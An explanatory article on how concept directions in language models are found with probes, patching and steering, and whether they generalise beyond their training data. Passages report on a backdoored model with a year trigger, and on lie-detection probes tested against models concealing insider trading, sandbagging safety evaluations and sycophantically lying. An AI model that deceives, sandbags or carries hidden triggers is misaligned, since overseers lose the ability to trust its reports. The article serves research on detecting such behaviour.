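# Out-of-distribution generalisation of concept directions in language models

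## Concept directions and how they are found and scored

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as truth, deception or grammatical number. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, use these directions to detect a concept, to change a model's behaviour, and to argue that the model represents the concept at all. They find each direction using a particular set of examples. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of whether the direction still represents the same concept on other kinds of examples. This matters in practice because people who build a lie detector for a language model want it to work on lies unlike the ones in their dataset.

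### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. For every token it computes a vector of several thousand numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one after another. The vector at a given layer and token position is an *activation*, or internal state. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not overwrite this vector but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as

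h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of (attention_k + MLP_k)

where h_0 is the vector for the bare token, attention_k is what layer k brings in from other token positions, and MLP_k is what the layer's feed-forward network computes at the same position. This running total is the *residual stream*. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, point out that it is a bottleneck: information from the input can affect the output only if it is present at some token position in every layer's residual stream. That makes it the usual place to look for a concept.

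The *linear representation hypothesis* is that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in this space. Adding φ to the state h strengthens the concept, and the projection φ·h (the two vectors multiplied entry by entry and summed) measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept the model uses, while the weak version covers only some.

The strong version is false as stated. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a concept that failed was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, layer, concept and dataset. Two of their cases show why the dataset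 and the concept matter. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogy questions (king is to queen as man is to what?) and under 30% on a larger collection. In a small network trained on records of Othello games, linear classifiers could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers redefined the concept as "my stone" versus "your stone", accuracy on the same boards was 99%.

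### Directions from labels

Grammatical number is a convenient example. Arora and colleagues use pairs such as "The author near the senators", which takes *is*, and "The authors near the senators", which takes *are*. To find a direction for number, a researcher runs many such phrases through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and labels each activation singular or plural.

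A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that learns to predict the label from the activation while the model itself stays fixed. With logistic regression it has the form

P(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The vector w is then the concept direction, and w·h is an example's score. The *difference of means* needs no such training: average the plural activations, average the singular ones, and subtract one average from the other.

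These two recipes can give quite different vectors from the same data. The difference of means ignores how widely the examples scatter within each class, whereas a classifier leans away from noisy coordinates. Imagine two coordinates on each of which the class means lie 2 units apart. Within each class the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16, and the two are uncorrelated. The difference of means weights them equally. Fisher's discriminant, which corrects for scatter, weights them 2 to 1/8, or 16 to 1. (Logistic regression arrives at the same direction in the ideal case of bell-shaped classes with equal scatter and unlimited data.)

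The usual score for such a direction is its *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, suppose three plural sentences score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three singular ones score 1, 0 and −1. The plural sentence scores higher in eight of the nine plural–singular pairs (the exception is 0.5 against 1), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Changing the sign of the direction in this example would give 1/9. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a detector can keep an excellent AUROC on new data and still misclassify most of it if all the scores have shifted past the old threshold.

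Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show how much a direction's score can depend on the method used to find it. They tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using an *in-distribution held-out test*, which scores each direction on unseen examples drawn in the same way as those used for fitting. A regularised form of Fisher's discriminant reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means, computed from the same activations, reached 0.60 to 0.89.

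### Directions from interventions

Neither recipe uses the model's output. The alternative is to change the activation and see whether the answer changes. In *patching*, also known as an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, replaces part or all of an activation in the base run with its value from the source run, and lets the base run continue. For example, if the base is the sentence with *author*, the source is the one with *authors*, and the patched model continues with *are*, the transferred values were enough to change the verb's number. *Whole-state patching* replaces the entire activation at a location and requires no training. It is good for finding locations, but it transfers everything in the activation, not only the noun's number.

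To patch along a single direction d of length one, the researcher replaces only the component that lies along d:

h_new = h_b + d dᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b is the base activation and h_s is the source activation. The number dᵀ(h_s − h_b) is the difference between them along d. The formula multiplies d by this number and adds the result to h_b, which leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, offer a toy network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

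h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. To test whether neuron h₁ holds the first input, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Bringing the first input over from the source should change the answer to "true". The base state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source state is (0.60, 1.28). Patching neuron h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The two states differ by exactly d = (0.94, 0.34), so patching along d instead gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". The first input therefore has its own direction, which is not aligned with a neuron.

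In a real model nobody knows the angle in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. With the model frozen, gradient descent adjusts d, or a subspace of several directions, until patching along it makes the model give a desired counterfactual answer. For a single direction and a pair of sentences like those above, training minimises

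−log P(source's answer | base input, patched along d)

summed over many base–source pairs. A direction trained on the model's answers naturally moves those answers furthest. Across the 29 linguistic tasks of *CausalGym*, in a model with a billion parameters, patching along the DAS direction shifted the log-odds towards the source's answer by 10.74 on average, against 3.66 for a linear probe, 3.17 for the difference of means and 0.03 for a random direction. Arora and colleagues put much of that lead down to the access DAS has to the model's outputs during training.

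Log-odds measure how far an answer moves. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of patches after which the model's answer matches the one predicted by a hypothesised algorithm. The toy network has four possible inputs, so there are sixteen base–source pairs. If d carries the first input, the patched answer should be "true" exactly when the source has x₁ = 1 and the base has x₂ = 1. Patching along d gives the predicted answer on all sixteen pairs, so its IIA is 100%. Patching neuron h₁ fails only on the pair worked through above, so its IIA is 15/16, or 94%, even though that neuron mixes the two inputs. A patch that changes nothing would still match the algorithm on twelve of the sixteen pairs, or 75%, which makes the 94% less impressive. An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of pairs tested and whether they were new. Geiger and colleagues reported IIA on the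 training pairs, while *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports it on pairs held out from training.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation as the model runs, giving h + αd, to push the model's behaviour towards or away from the concept. The direction may come from any of the methods above. Unlike patching, steering needs no source input.

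### Three claims that researchers run together

A report that a model "has a direction for truth" may mean that truth can be decoded from the model's internal state, that the direction tracks truth rather than something correlated with it, or that the model uses the direction to produce its answer. A high AUROC on held-out examples supports the first claim for that data. It does not settle the second or third, and neither of those implies the other.

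Barez and colleagues describe a case in which decoding was very accurate but revealed little about the concept. MacDiarmid and co-workers studied a model with a backdoor, one that behaves normally until its prompt contains a trigger such as the year 2024. They took the difference of means between prompts in which the assistant answers yes and prompts in which it answers no to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". That direction picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the fitting prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Their explanation was that triggered and untriggered inputs differ so much inside this model that many directions would separate them. The direction can still be useful as a safety filter, but its accuracy does not establish that it represents the model's own sense of being dangerous.

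Even a subspace with a perfect IIA may not encode the concept itself. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, such as *taxi* and *car*. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 100%. But when the researchers divided that subspace further, it consisted almost entirely of separate representations of the two words (IIA 97–98%), from which the model could compute the relation. The same division failed on a network that judges whether objects match (IIA near 50%), so that network does seem to encode sameness itself.

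An activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Amnesic probing tests for use by deleting the activation's component along the probe's direction and measuring whether the model's performance suffers. If it doesn't, the information may still matter, since the model may have a second copy. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the experiments that introduced amnesic probing found that a probe's accuracy need not correspond to the information's importance to the task. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in two Llama models, directions for hierarchical relations both decoded well and changed the words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, they often decoded reasonably well but had only a weak effect on the predictions. Patching can make a model seem to use information that it normally doesn't, because it may change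 the answer through a *dormant pathway*, a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

### Out of distribution, for a direction

An example is out of distribution for a direction when it comes from a different source than the examples used to find the direction, even if the model was trained on similar text. The examples may differ in topic, as when a truth direction fitted on statements about cities is tested on statements about chemistry. They may differ in format. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which a shift in style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance performance. They may also differ in context, as when the model is instructed to lie. Fitting a probe only on cases where the model answers truthfully can't show whether the probe tracks the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give.

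The most informative change is to the correlation between the concept and a *confound*, another attribute that accompanies it in the data. True statements are often also likely, so a probe for truth may instead detect likelihood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) introduces a dataset in which true statements tend to be unlikely, and others in which truth conflicts with the beliefs of the persona the model is playing or with following its instructions.

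A *transfer test* is any test on a dataset built differently from the training data. A *conflict test* is a transfer test in which the concept and a named confound take opposite values. A conflict test is also an adversarial test, which here means only that someone built it to make an interpretation fail. It need not involve an attacker or inputs altered to fool the model.

Suppose a truth direction scores an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out examples, and patching along it changes the model's answers as predicted. What can we conclude from these results about truth in this model?

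## Why a high held-out score does not identify the concept

### What the held-out test guarantees

Suppose a researcher fixes a direction and a threshold, then draws n new examples independently from the source that supplied the training examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the accuracy measured on them is far from the true accuracy, meaning the accuracy over the whole source:

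P(|measured − true| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With n = 1,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when t is 0.043. So if the measured accuracy is 95%, the true accuracy is between about 90.7% and 99.3%, with 95% confidence. For AUROC, with 500 positive and 500 negative examples, the same reasoning gives a margin of about 6 points.

The guarantee weakens if the researcher tries 70 directions and reports whichever does best on the test set. The margin for accuracy then grows from 4.3 to 6.3 points, because any of the 70 might have scored well by chance. More data shrinks the margin, to 0.14 points for a single direction and a million examples. But those examples would all come from the same source. If true statements from that source are usually also likely ones, this pattern will appear in every large sample, and the inequality holds whether the direction tracks truth or likelihood.

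### Two scores with the same AUROC

Klein (2026) gives a simple example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and let N be 1 for a likely statement and 0 for an unlikely one. The example compares two scores, T and T + aN, where a is between 0 and 1. The second score is at least 1 for every true statement and at most a for every false one, so both scores rank all true statements above all false ones and have an AUROC of 1. But if N changes while T stays the same, only the second score changes, by a.

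With a larger weight on the confound, the AUROC starts to depend on the mix of examples. Take a = 1.5. There are four kinds of statement:

| T | N | Score T + 1.5N | Share of its class if N agrees with T in 90% | Share of its class if N agrees with T in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% |

A true statement scores below a false one only when the true one is unlikely (a score of 1) and the false one is likely (a score of 1.5). If truth and likelihood agree 90% of the time, a random true–false pair is of this kind with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the AUROC is 0.99. If they agree 10% of the time, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the AUROC is 0.19. In general, the AUROC is 1 − (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the rate of agreement. The truth direction with an AUROC of 0.98 could be producing exactly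 this score, tested on data where truth and likelihood agree about 86% of the time.

A researcher who thinks to label N can often find the problem in the existing test set. If the set has 500 statements of each class, and truth and N agree in 90% of them, it contains about 50 unlikely truths and 50 likely falsehoods, and the AUROC on those hundred is 0. (If truth and N agree in every example, no relabelling of the data can separate them.) With a = 0.5, however, the AUROC is 1 even on those hundred, and only changing N alone would show that the score depends on N.

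### Why training picks up the confound

Real scores are noisy, so using N can improve performance in training. Suppose T and T + 0.5N both have Gaussian noise with variance 1/8. When T and N agree on 90% of examples, the first score has an AUROC of 0.977 and the second 0.993. When they agree on only 10%, the first stays at 0.977 and the second falls to 0.867. If the held-out data has 90% agreement, choosing the higher AUROC therefore selects the second score, which generalises worse.

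A probe may use the confound even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a best-case setup, where the concept and the confound occupy separate coordinates of the activation and the concept's coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which chooses the separating boundary farthest from the nearest examples. (Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it can separate the classes and trains for long enough.) Kumar and colleagues assume only that the confound lines up with the label among the examples nearest to the boundary that uses the concept alone. They show that the max-margin probe then gives the confound some weight.

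Four examples, each written as (concept, confound), show why. The positives are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A boundary based on the concept alone separates the classes, with the nearest examples at distance 1. Weighting both coordinates equally increases that distance to 1.41, the largest possible. A probe that maximises this distance therefore scores each example by concept + confound, even though the confound matches the label in only two of the four. It misclassifies a new positive at (1, −1.5).

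Balancing the confound across the whole dataset therefore does not fully protect this kind of probe. The difference of means has no confound component here, because the class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), but it gains one when the concept and confound are correlated across the dataset. If a confound coded as +1 or −1 agrees with the label 90% of the time, its class averages are 0.8 and −0.8, and the difference of means has a confound component of 1.6.

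Klein simulated 256-dimensional activations in which the concept and confound had perpendicular directions. When the two agreed in half the training examples, flipping the confound barely changed the average score for any standard fitting method, including logistic regression and the difference of means. When they agreed in 90% of the examples, flipping it changed the score by about three-quarters of the gap between the classes. Making the two directions overlap caused a similar dependence on the confound even with balanced training, but the AUROC of those methods changed by at most 0.03. In real text, Klein found that balanced training removed most of the systematic effect, so the four-example case is better read as an example of a possible failure than as an estimate of its frequency.

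### When there are more concepts than dimensions

In all these examples, a better probe could have found the concept's direction. A better probe may not be enough if a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions (*superposition*). Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that every linear probe can fail even when an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions.

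For example, a model might represent three on-or-off concepts in two dimensions, with directions A = (0.5, 0.5), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The activation is the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are on. In the three-dimensional space of the concepts, a flat boundary separates "A on" from "A off". If A occurs in the training data only with B on and C off, every example with A is at (1.5, 0.5). The examples without A are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The max-margin probe for A is then "first coordinate above 1.25", which correctly classifies any number of held-out examples of these combinations.

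When A occurs with C instead, the activation is (0.5, 1.5) and the probe misses A. When A occurs alone, the activation is (0.5, 0.5), in the middle of the four examples without A, so no straight line can classify all five correctly. The activation still contains the information about A, which is on exactly when the coordinates end in .5, but a linear probe cannot express that rule.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with up to 10,000 concepts and tested on combinations that the training data lacked. In the smaller simulations, with up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was right 83% of the time. Sparse coding, which searches afresh for the few concepts that could have produced each activation, reached 92% using concept directions it had learned, and about 97% using the true ones. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that do this decomposition in a single pass, had no consistent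 advantage over linear probes. The conference abstract by Barin-Pacela and colleagues blames the single pass for their failures, while a later version of the paper blames the directions they learn.)

The paper also estimates that, for a million concepts with a hundred active at once, recovery needs about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and 20,000 with linear ones. A typical model has 4,096. These estimates come from growth-rate formulas with the unknown constants set to 1, so they give a reason to expect a gap between linear and nonlinear methods but don't reliably show its size.

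Nobody has shown this failure in a real language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6% across in-distribution tests on eight ordinary datasets.

### Control tasks and what the probe learns by itself

Researchers doubted probes well before these results, but for different reasons. One worry was that a flexible probe might learn the task on its own, using the activation only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for part-of-speech probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising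 each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*.

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra tenth of a point on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's activations contain more information about them than the linear probe found. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's second layer gave a slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than its first but a higher selectivity (31.4 points), perhaps because word identity is harder to read there.

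*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language, because *love* would always be a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model for the task would be a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

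Even an ideal control task would not help with confounds. Its tags are assigned to words at random, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with each word. A probe can pick up a confound without memorising, because the confound is a real attribute that the model represents. If the activation contains both the target concept T and a confound N, a probe that computes T + aN can be just as selective as one that computes T.

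### Amnesic probing and what the model uses

Another early worry was that a model might not use the information a probe decodes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information and checking how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common label.

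Deleting coarse part-of-speech information from BERT's final layer cut its word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so having fewer dimensions does not fully explain the loss. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, marginally higher than before. BERT evidently did not need the information at that layer, although it may have used it earlier.

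Elazar and colleagues warned that their classifiers might rely on features that merely correlate with the label. To test for this, they gave the model the true labels after the deletion, retrained its output layer, and checked whether accuracy recovered, which it mostly did. But recovery is ambiguous, as they acknowledged, because the labels can also make up for the loss of something else. If the deletion removed a confound that correlates with part of speech, the true part-of-speech labels are a good substitute for it.

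The four examples from earlier show how amnesic probing can go wrong. Deleting the probe's direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). A model that answers from the confound alone would then lose the information it needs on half the examples, and amnesic probing would count the resulting errors as evidence that the model used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues produced this error deliberately. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then ran the deletion procedure on data in which the concept was correlated with the task label to varying degrees. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Accuracy stayed above chance only when the concept and label were uncorrelated, and fell to chance at every other level of correlation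 they tried.

Some of the damage in such experiments comes from a crude deletion method and can be avoided. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the BERT experiment for three properties. For two of them, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the targeted ones, because the original procedure removes hundreds of directions. They got cleaner results both by deleting one difference-of-means direction per class and by using LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the label. With these methods, coarse part of speech accounted for 7 and 4 points of BERT's accuracy respectively, compared with 32 in the original experiment.

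Confounds remain a problem even when the deletion is more precise. LEACE removes all linear correlation between the activations and the label in the data used for the deletion, so it must also remove some of the linearly readable information about any confound that correlates with the label in those data.

### Which evidence licenses which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because the claims go further than the evidence. They sort both on a ladder of three rungs that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example:

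- *Association.* A probe predicts refusal from an activation. This licenses the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- *Intervention.* Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. This licenses a claim about the effect on the prompts tested. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get round it.
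- *Counterfactual.* For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a certain change to the activation would have made it refuse. This is a claim about that run alone.

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues also require *identifiability*, meaning that the evidence must rule out rival explanations. If several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the evidence supports only what they have in common.

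They also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the methods allowed. That figure depends on reading common verbs such as "encodes" as causal. They grant that these verbs may just be a habit of the field, so the count is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong findings.

The claim "this score tracks T" is about association, and so is a held-out AUROC, so claim and evidence are on the same rung. The AUROC still fails to support the claim because it is consistent with both T and T + aN. The problem is entirely one of identifiability, and evidence from a higher rung need not fix it. Patching along a direction that mixes truth with likelihood may well change the model's answer as predicted, since the direction contains some of each. A conflict test exposes T + 1.5N immediately, without any intervention on the model. Well-chosen examples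 can therefore be better evidence of what a direction represents than results from a higher rung.

Some counterfactual claims are also easier to check than their place on the ladder implies. A researcher can switch off a language model's randomness, run the same prompt again with one activation changed, and see what the model would have done with that change. In medicine, nobody can rerun the same patient with a different treatment. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and claims about a concept are still hard to check. To know what the model would have done had the statement been false and otherwise the same, a researcher must know which change to the activation amounts to that, and this is what is in doubt.

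Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and co-workers a pragmatic objection to the whole programme, that a method should be judged by its success on well-chosen practical tasks and need not recover the model's true internal variables. They reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass there and fail on the real goal. The objection is sound for a detector used only on data like its test data. If the confound still agrees with lying in 90% of cases, T + 1.5N has an AUROC of 0.99 whatever it represents. But that rate may change for a lie detector meant for new kinds of lie, so the reply is right in that case. Its builders need either an estimate of how often the confound will accompany lying in the new cases, or a score that does not depend on the confound. Joshi and colleagues suggest that their framework can help predict which changes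 in the data will cause a failure, but they leave testing this to future work.

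## Testing a probe on datasets it was not trained on

The most direct way to find out how a probe behaves on other data is to test it on some. Researchers usually take several datasets, train a probe on each, and test every probe on all of them. They put the AUROCs in a grid with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores, and the other cells hold the transfer scores.

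### Early hopes and doubts

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of simple true and false statements, each with its own topic and sentence pattern. In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified claims about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The two datasets share no topic and hardly any wording, so the probes must have learned something fairly abstract.

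Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes from an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell failed on statements containing the word "not". According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, they hold that existing probes fail to generalise and are unlikely to measure what a model believes.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe could fail on negated statements because it relies on how closely the terms in a statement are associated. *Paris* and *France* are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. Close association therefore goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Training on statements together with their negations removes the correlation between association and truth, and it improved transfer. Training on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together also improved transfer, even to test sets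 unrelated to numbers.

A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text was also good at telling true statements from false ones in the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95. It did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Truth probes that do well on both kinds of dataset therefore can't be detecting likelihood alone.

For deception, the most encouraging result came from Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers at Apollo Research in 2025. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simple facts to state, under an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and trained a probe to tell which instruction was in force. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on much richer scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming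 on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a replication that found a discrepancy in the code for setting the threshold. The corrected figure is 73.2%. (The correction does not affect the AUROCs.)

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

By 2025 the literature contained both impressive transfers and outright failures. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to explain both with one large grid. Their model was Llama 3.3 70B, and their first five datasets covered different kinds of truth:

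- definitional (a triangle has three sides)
- empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level)
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor)
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

The researchers added a dataset of *sycophantic lying*, in which the model changes its answer to please the user. They asked the model science and mathematics questions without context and took each answer as the model's belief. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. The lies are the cases where the model abandoned its own answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest cases, the user favoured the model's original answer and the model gave it again. The model agreed with the user in both sets of cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

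In the *expectation-inverted* dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie. The grid also included three existing tests of deception: insider trading, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and role-played lying.

Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 when tested on the dataset they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance.

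The AUROC of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying is surprising because the labels in that dataset are the reverse of literal truth. A probe that still tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would have an AUROC near 1, so these probes did neither. Conflict tests are used to determine whether probes follow truth, role-play or compliance with instructions.

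Part of the failure on sycophancy seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, which had not been post-trained. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 (70 billion parameters) and 0.59 (8 billion). In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly, so it depends somewhat on how the probes are fitted.

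### What the joint probe shows

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that probes trained on one kind of truth fail because they don't find it.

The result shows that one direction can separate the classes in every dataset, but this can happen even if the datasets have nothing in common. Suppose that empirical truths and falsehoods differ only in the first coordinate of the activation (+1 or −1, with the second at 0), and honest and sycophantic answers differ only in the second (+1 or −1, with the first at 0). A probe trained on either dataset would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the other. The sum of the two coordinates would classify both datasets perfectly, although the model in this example represents two unrelated things. The sum would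 do no better than chance on a third kind of lie that differs from the truth only in a third coordinate.

The joint probe's test examples also came from the same datasets as its training examples, so its score is an in-distribution result. A stricter test trains the probe without one dataset and then tests it on that dataset. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *The Geometry of Lies* on the same Llama model, using five datasets of lies from the Liars' Bench benchmark and a sixth dataset of instructed lies. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. Probes trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850. More varied training data therefore helped with new kinds of lie, but the average remained well below the in-distribution 0.983.

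Ying and colleagues looked for both general and specific directions by applying the delete-and-retrain procedure from amnesic probing to all the datasets together. Each of the first five directions classified every dataset fairly well. The first was 85% accurate on logical truths and 100% on insider trading. After also deleting directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, they trained new probes on each dataset separately. Most of these probes still did well on their own dataset but were near chance on the others.

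Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to erase the linear information about one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the others. The retrained probes remained perfect on their own datasets. They still transferred to some of the other datasets but failed completely on others, depending on which kind of truth had been erased. They conclude that truth directions range from those that work everywhere to those that work in only one domain, with many in between.

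A direction that separates the classes in only one dataset may reflect a confound peculiar to that dataset. Gemini wrote most of the true and false statements, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have left small regularities in the false versions. Decoding can't distinguish a truth direction specific to fiction from one that tracks a quirk in how Gemini rewrites fictional facts.

Steering provides some evidence that the domain-specific directions are more than quirks. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The questions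 were all factual, which favours directions found on factual data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did worse than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. In that case, the general direction would be useful for detection even though the model doesn't use the sum itself, as with the sum of two coordinates above.

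### Comparing the directions themselves

One might expect two probes that track the same concept to point the same way. Researchers usually compare their directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In earlier work, Azizian and co-workers found that truth directions from different tasks were nearly perpendicular and took this as evidence that models represent truth separately for each task.

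Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero as well, even between probes that transferred to each other almost perfectly. The trouble is that the ordinary cosine counts all 8,192 dimensions of the activation equally, while the activations in their data vary mainly along fewer than 100. In the remaining dimensions a probe's weights hardly affect its scores, so two probes can differ there without ever disagreeing about an example. Ying and colleagues therefore used the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, which weights the dimensions by how much the test data vary:

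cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. If w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 100 in the test data, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83.

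Researchers measured how similar each probe was to a probe trained on the test dataset, then plotted that similarity against the first probe's AUROC on the test dataset. A straight line explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98) when they measured similarity with the Mahalanobis cosine, and 56% when they used the ordinary cosine.

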